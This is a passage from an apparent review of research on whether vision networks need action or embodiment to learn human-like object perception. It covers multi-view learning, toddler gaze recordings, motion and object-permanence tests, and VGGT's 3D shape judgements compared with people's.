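No single ingredient dominated, and the combination worked much better than any one alone. For the colour schedule, the error was 90.8 per cent with full colour throughout, 87.3 per cent with the stages mixed at random and 84.8 per cent with the stages in their natural order. More than half of the benefit therefore came from including greyish pictures, and the rest from showing them first. Reversing the stages gave an error of 94.1 per cent, which was worse than using full colour throughout.

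The team then applied the method to about 35,000 frames from child S. They used the infant-like schedule for the first 30 per cent of training and standard alterations afterwards, and kept the continuity task throughout. In all four combinations of learning method and network design, the method improved recognition of objects in the child's surroundings by 0.5 to 8 points and reduced errors on corrupted pictures of those objects.

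The evidence about shape was weaker. The networks' shape bias ranged from 19 to 45 per cent and in one case barely changed, though Cai and colleagues describe it as human-like. They used only three categories and a formula that tends to give lower scores than the usual one, so these figures aren't comparable with those of Lu and colleagues. They also tested the networks on silhouettes of the three categories, where guessing would be right a third of the time. One network's accuracy rose from 51 to 62 per cent, and another's fell from 54 to 41.

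CATDiet also helped a network judge depth. The team trained a classifier on the network's internal numbers to tell which of two objects in a computer-generated scene was closer, then tested it on three views of a visual cliff from a crawling infant's position. It got all three right, which would happen one time in eight by guessing. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that depth perception develops through experience and is not inborn, but a network that learns to judge depth can't show how infants do it. The result does suggest that a learner can pick up useful depth cues without walking, unlike the kittens in Held and Hein's first experiment. But the kittens were tested on whether they avoided an edge, which is a different skill from judging depth in a picture.

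### Human-like biases without action

None of these networks moved or touched anything, and those of Lu and colleagues were not shown objects from changing viewpoints either. One of them still had about as strong a preference for shape as a young child. A passive learner can acquire this preference from altered photographs, so people's preference for shape is poor evidence that they learned to see by handling things.

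A shape bias in these networks doesn't show that children acquire theirs in the same way, or that the networks see as people do. The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on restyled pictures also had a strong shape bias but still tended to make different errors from people, and networks with infant-like training could too.

The largest remaining failures are in finding shapes hidden in a scene, separating objects from their backgrounds and learning words from ordinary speech. Acting might help with the last two. A child who carries her cup around the house sees it against many backgrounds, and a parent is more likely to name what she is holding. But a passive learner could also benefit from both, if it had enough recordings and a method that could use them. Current networks are trained on about a hundredth of a child's visual experience, so it isn't clear from their failures whether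 they need to act or just need more of the same kind of recordings.

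## Networks trained with changing views, motion or action

A toddler who turns a mug over sees it from many sides and watches its surface move. She also has some sense of how she and the mug are moving, and she decides where to look and what to do next. Recordings from a child's head camera combine the effects of all these factors. In more controlled experiments, researchers can separate them by giving a network changing views of objects without motion, or a record of where a toddler looked without letting the network choose where to look.

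### Matching two views of one object

Someone holding a spoon can tell that it is the same spoon a moment later, even if she doesn't know what a spoon is. In *A Computational Account Of Self-Supervised Visual Learning From Egocentric Object Play*, Sanyal, Michelson and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing that two views show the same object could replace labels in training a network. A common self-supervised method trains a network to match two altered versions of one image. They adapted it to match two different views of one object.

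The images came from Toybox, a set of videos that people filmed with head-mounted cameras while turning objects in their hands. It has 30 objects in each of 12 categories, including mugs, spoons, toy ducks and toy trucks. If images i and j form a matching pair, the loss for image i is

loss = −log [ e^(s(i, j)/τ) / Σ e^(s(i, k)/τ) ],

where s is the similarity between the network's internal numbers for two images, and the sum covers every image in the batch except i. The constant τ, called the temperature, sets how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. Pandey and colleagues trained their transformers on the chick's surroundings with a similar loss.

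Suppose τ is 0.5 and two views of a mug have a similarity of 0.8. The batch also contains a duck and a truck, whose similarities to the first view are 0.2 and 0. The loss is about 0.41. Adding a second mug with a similarity of 0.7 to the first view raises the loss to 0.84. The program can then lower the loss by making the two mugs less similar, although they belong to the same category.

Sanyal and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 27 objects from each category and then froze it. They trained a linear classifier on the network's activations for some labelled images of the same objects, then tested the classifier on the other three objects in each category. Random guessing would be right about 8 per cent of the time.

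| What the network learned to match | Accuracy on new objects |
|---|---|
| Two altered versions of one image | 46.5% |
| Two images from one video of an object | 73.8% |
| Two images from any videos of an object | 71.9% |
| Images of any two objects in a category | 69.1% |
| Nothing (ordinary training with labels) | 73.6% |

Matching different views raised accuracy by 27 percentage points, to about the level of a network trained with labels. Matching different objects from the same category worked slightly less well, even though it used labels. Sanyal and colleagues think this is because the batch often contained other members of the category, which the loss treats like the second mug in the example.

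The benefit did not depend on a large change of view. Accuracy was between about 70 and 75 per cent when the two frames were 2 to 10 seconds apart, and 74 per cent when they were two-thirds of a second apart. In most of the videos, the object makes two full turns in about 20 seconds, so it turns roughly 24 degrees in two-thirds of a second. If the person turned it steadily, it should be facing the same way again after 10 seconds, yet accuracy with that gap was still 73 per cent. The network may therefore have gained as much from small changes in tilt and hand position as from seeing the other sides of the object.

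The network did not have to find the objects, because people had drawn boxes around them and the team cropped each image to its box. The final test used only 36 objects. The result is still good evidence that changing views can be far more useful than altered copies of single images, even when the network does not choose or cause those views.

### A simulated toddler at home

Without the boxes, a network also has to deal with whatever is behind the object. *Embodied vision for learning object representations* (Aubret, Teulière and Triesch, 2022) studied this with an agent in a realistic simulated home. The agent stood among two to six toys. At each step it turned a toy by up to 30 degrees and moved its eyes slightly, and after ten steps it turned its body towards the next toy. A network learned to match images that followed one another.

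This kind of learning preserves whatever stays the same from one image to the next. While the agent turns a toy bus, both the bus and the wall behind it stay the same, so training does not push the network to represent the bus and ignore the wall. The network's accuracy at recognising toys fell as the team increased the number of backgrounds in the home.

That seems to conflict with Orhan and Lake's suggestion that networks need to see objects against many backgrounds. Both could be true if the background has to change while the object stays the same. In the simulation, the network rarely had to match two images of one toy against different backgrounds, so each new background mostly gave it something else to represent. A child who carried the bus across the room would get pairs of images to match in which only the bus stayed the same.

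Aubret and colleagues then made the agent's view more like a toddler's in four ways. They kept the image sharp only near the centre of gaze, blurred things nearer or further away than the toy, and made the eye movements smaller so that the toy stayed near the centre. They also brought the toys 30 per cent closer, because toddlers have short arms. Closer toys were easier to recognise, both in the familiar home and against backgrounds from a new one. Bringing them closer also helped when the background did not vary, so part of the benefit came from the toys looking larger. The two kinds of blur helped the network recognise toys in the new home, and a combination of changes improved accuracy much more than any single change.

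The agent's body mattered here because it determined which images the network received. A script turned the agent to the next toy on its right and otherwise moved it at random, so the agent made no decisions. Someone could produce the same images with a camera and get the same result.

### Motion that single frames do not show

The networks in these two experiments processed one frame at a time, so they could not use movement within the image. Movement can reveal an object that is invisible in a still picture. *Modeling shape-from-motion processing in the primate dorsoventral visual pathways* describes a test with 2,520 videos of abstract solid shapes, each lasting 400 milliseconds. The shape and the background had the same kind of high-contrast texture, which camouflaged the shape until it turned. People matched these shapes across different textures almost perfectly.

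Motion also helps people with objects that they can already see. *Motion-Dependent Object Perception Reveals Limits of Current Video Neural Networks* reports that people judged an object's position and size better when it was moving. Several video networks also did better when objects moved. Networks that process single images did not, although they did about as well as video networks on still objects. The networks that best matched the human pattern also had internal responses more like those of neurons in the macaque's inferotemporal cortex. The networks differ in both design and training, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from learning from videos.

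In *Better, But Not Sufficient*, Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026) recorded from 131 sites in the inferotemporal cortex of two monkeys watching 300-millisecond videos. Networks trained on still images predicted the neurons' early responses fairly well, but not their responses about half a second after the video began. Video networks predicted these later responses slightly better.

The team also trained a program to work out from the later responses which way an object in an ordinary video was moving. They then tested the program on altered videos, in which random pixels moved as the object had. Any single frame looked like noise. The program still worked with the monkeys' neural responses, but its accuracy fell to chance with responses from the networks, including the video networks.

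This suggests that the monkeys' neurons represent "moving left" in much the same way for a truck and for a patch of moving noise, while the networks' representation depends on what is moving. The networks may still have had some information about the motion of the noise, which a program trained on the altered videos might have found. Dunnhofer and colleagues suggest training networks on tasks that reward generalising motion from one moving thing to another, which would not require the networks to act.

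Standard networks also do not reproduce the motion aftereffect. After someone has watched steady movement in one direction, a stationary object can seem to have shifted the other way. In the macaque's inferotemporal cortex, signals for the object's position shift too, although the image is the same. Current video networks show no such shift. They may lack a mechanism that adapts to recent input as neurons do, and more experience with objects would not give them one.

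### Objects that go out of sight

Video world models are networks that learn to predict parts of a video from other parts. Good prediction might require a network to keep track of things that are temporarily hidden. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) tests this by comparing a network's prediction for the region where a ball is hidden with its internal numbers for two possible scenes, one with the ball and one without. If p stands for the numbers with the ball, a for those without it and z for the prediction, the measure is

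α = (z − a) · (p − a) / ‖p − a‖².

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The value is 1 if the prediction matches the scene with the ball and 0 if it matches the scene without the ball. Suppose the two scenes differ by (2, 0) and the prediction differs from the scene without the ball by (1, 5). The value is then 2 divided by 4, or 0.5, which means the prediction is halfway towards the scene with the ball. The error of 5 has no effect because the ball doesn't change the second number.

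For a stationary ball, the value stayed between 0.44 and 0.57, so the prediction was about halfway between the two scenes. For a moving ball it soon fell below one half, and for a ball in a closed box it was below one half throughout. When a moving ball had left the scene, the value was only 0.15 to 0.19, so the networks retained some information about where a hidden ball was, but usually too little to count as a prediction that the ball was still there. Showing the networks the ball for longer before it disappeared made little difference.

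Young infants appear to keep track of hidden objects before they can handle them well, so it is hard to attribute the networks' failure to never having handled objects.

A network could also use motion to learn what counts as an object. *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion* (2026) proposes a system that learns without labels from things that move together, and then recognises objects by appearance alone. This follows the idea from Kellman and Spelke's work that infants use common motion to see an object as one thing. The system does not have to cause the motion it learns from.

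### Learning from camera positions and depth

People get information about their own position from balance, their muscles and having two eyes. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested networks that had learned from similar information. Each training example was a set of pictures of one natural scene, taken from different places. The network predicted where the camera had been for each picture and how far away each visible point was, and the training program compared these predictions with the correct answers.

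The main network was VGGT, a transformer with no built-in rules about geometry or objects. It also predicts how reliable its depth estimates are. For one pixel, its depth loss is roughly

loss = c × error − α log c,

where the error includes mistakes in depth and in how depth changes between neighbouring pixels, c is the network's confidence, and α is now a positive constant. High confidence makes an error more costly, but the second term rewards it. For a given error, the loss is lowest when c equals α divided by the error. A point with an expected error of 0.1 should therefore get five times as much confidence as a point with an expected error of 0.5.

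Bonnen and colleagues used this confidence to solve puzzles that the network had not trained on. In a typical puzzle, two pictures show the same object from different viewpoints, a third shows a different object, and the task is to find the odd one out. The objects included chairs, tables and invented shapes with no name or use.

The team gave VGGT the pictures two at a time. When both pictures show the same chair, many points on the chair appear in both, and the network can use them to estimate depth. When the chairs differ, fewer points match and the network's confidence should fall. Suppose its average confidence is 5 for pictures A and A′, 2 for A and B, and 2.5 for A′ and B. The pairs that include A average 3.5, those that include A′ average 3.75, and those that include B average only 2.25, so the network's answer is B.

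More than 300 people (350, according to a conference abstract by Bonnen and colleagues) did about 25,000 trials online. None saw the same object in more than one main trial, and none were told whether their answers were right. The team rescaled accuracy so that 0 per cent is the accuracy expected from guessing and 100 per cent is a perfect score. The last column converts this back to ordinary accuracy for a puzzle with three pictures.

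| Observer | Normalised accuracy | Share of three-picture puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 83.0% | 89% |
| People | 78.9% | 86% |
| DINOv2-Large, which processes single images | 28.5% | 52% |

VGGT's small lead over people was not statistically clear across the 21 sets of trials. VGGT uses DINOv2-Large as its image encoder, so VGGT's later layers extracted or added information that comparing the encoder's responses did not reveal.

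Changing views during training may not explain the whole difference. VGGT processes two pictures together, whereas DINOv2 processed each picture separately and the team compared its overall responses to them. Three other networks trained on multiple views did not reach human accuracy, so this kind of training is not enough by itself. A stronger test would compare networks of the same design that differ only in their training pictures.

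### The match with people's errors and reaction times

Puzzles that were hard for VGGT also tended to be hard for people. Bonnen and colleagues took the network's confidence in the pair it judged to match, subtracted its average confidence in the other two pairs, and sorted the trials into 30 groups by the result. People were right 63.0 per cent of the time in the group with the smallest difference and 92.5 per cent of the time in the group with the largest. Across the groups, the correlation between this difference and human accuracy was 0.83.

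To compare VGGT with human reaction times, the team found the earliest of 24 layers at which the model's responses identified the odd one out and kept doing so in every later layer. People took longer over puzzles that needed more layers (correlation 0.80), with average times in different groups ranging from about 3.2 to 4.2 seconds.

Both correlations use averages over groups of trials, which hide much of the variation between individual trials. When the team controlled for the network's confidence, the correlation between layers and reaction time was only 0.16, though still statistically significant. The error measure also covers only which puzzles people get wrong, not which wrong picture they choose.

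Bonnen and colleagues acknowledge that the match in timing may reflect how hard the puzzles are for any observer. People move their eyes between the pictures and gather evidence over several seconds, while VGGT processes them in a single pass with no sharp centre of vision. VGGT's spatial training also differed from a child's experience. The camera positions were given in a fixed frame of reference, not as the viewer's own movements, and the depth values were not the cues that people get from two eyes.

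VGGT learned passively, without moving the camera or touching anything, yet it reaches human accuracy at a task on which networks trained on single images do badly. This is also evidence against the claim that a learner needs built-in principles about objects for this task, although it can't show how children learn it.

The task covers only part of what people know about objects. VGGT can match two views of a mug without classifying it as a mug or representing that mugs hold coffee. The puzzles did not test whether VGGT could recognise a mug in a sketch, or a new mug with a different shape.

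### Where toddlers look

VGGT's training did not involve choosing viewpoints, but a toddler decides where to look several times a second. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (Yu, Aubret and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these choices produce better training material. It used recordings of 38 toddlers and their caregivers playing together with 24 toys for about 15 minutes while wearing head cameras and eye trackers.

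From each frame, the team cut out a patch, covering 14 degrees of the visual field, around the point where the person was looking. They then trained a network to match patches that were close together in time. For comparison, they trained other networks on patches from the centre of the frame, as if the eyes never moved, or from random places. They also repeated the experiment with much larger patches, which resemble ordinary head-camera video. Finally, they trained a classifier to recognise the 24 toys and tested it on recordings from pairs not used to train the networks.

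| Position and size of the patch | Toddlers' recordings | Adults' recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Real gaze, small patch | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Centre of the frame, small patch | 83.8% | 82.9% |
| Random position, small patch | 73.6% | 74.2% |
| Real gaze, large patch | 80.5% | 79.1% |
| Centre of the frame, large patch | 78.4% | 76.3% |

Training on small patches that followed a toddler's gaze was about 8 points better than training on the large central patch. The narrower view added 5.4 points even without eye movements, and following the real gaze added another 2.5. The benefit of a narrower view fits what Aubret and colleagues found about backgrounds, since a small patch can contain most of a toy and little of the room.

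Gaze appears more important in the comparison with random positions, but random patches will often miss the toys altogether. The test also favoured real gaze somewhat, because its images came from moments when people were looking at a toy. The test used the same 24 toys as the training, so it measured recognition of those particular toys from different views, not recognition of new members of a category.

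Toddlers' gaze seemed to have one advantage over adults' for training networks. Networks trained on toddlers' recordings did best when they matched patches up to 1.5 seconds apart, while those trained on adults' recordings got worse as the gap grew. Toddlers looked for longer at the toys they were holding, so a patch from a second later was more likely to show the same toy from another side. When Yu and colleagues trained each network on one person's recording, those trained on toddlers' recordings did better on average. Orhan and Lake found no clear advantage for children's recordings, but the recordings they used covered everyday life and didn't include where the children were looking.

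These results show that an active learner's choices can produce useful data for a passive one, but not that making the choices helps, because the network was given the toddlers' gaze and did not choose where to look. The toddlers were also at least a year old and could presumably already recognise many things. A beginner who does not yet know which parts of a scene are toys might choose less useful views.

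### Learners that choose their own actions

None of the networks in this section controlled their input, except the simulated chicks tested by Pak and colleagues, which controlled their own movements. But the chicks' task differed too much from the passive networks' task for the results to show whether control helped.

The gaze recordings could be used in a fairly simple test of whether a network learns more when it chooses what to learn from. Each frame shows more than one patch, so a network could choose which one to learn from next. A second network, with different starting weights, would receive the same patches in the same order. Half of the pairs could swap roles, so that neither set of starting weights had an advantage. If the networks that chose learned more, it would probably be because they picked patches that suited what they still had to learn.

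An experiment with recordings would test only the choice of where to look, because a network cannot turn over a recorded mug to see its base. In a simulated home, an agent could learn which toys to pick up and how to turn them, while passive networks received the same images, some with a record of the agent's movements and some without.

In the object-play study, matching views from someone else's videos worked about as well as labels for learning to recognise toys, so there is little obvious need for control in that task. Control might be more useful for learning about causes, such as what makes a mug tip over.

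### Training on people's judgements

Researchers can also make networks more like people without giving them more views or any control over those views. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues did this in 2024 using people's judgements of similarity. People had looked at three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out, often based on what the things were rather than their exact shape. The team trained one network to imitate these judgements, then used it to adjust the internal numbers of several existing image networks. The adjusted networks agreed better with people about which things are alike and generalised better to some out-of-distribution images.

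These networks had no body, so a network can represent objects in a more human-like way without handling them itself. But the people who made the judgements had handled objects all their lives. Someone may judge a mug to be more like a jug than like a roll of tape because people drink from mugs and pour from jugs. A network that learns from that judgement benefits from some of that person's experience, much as CLIP may when it learns from captions. So this kind of training can't show whether anyone could have formed the same concepts without interacting with objects.
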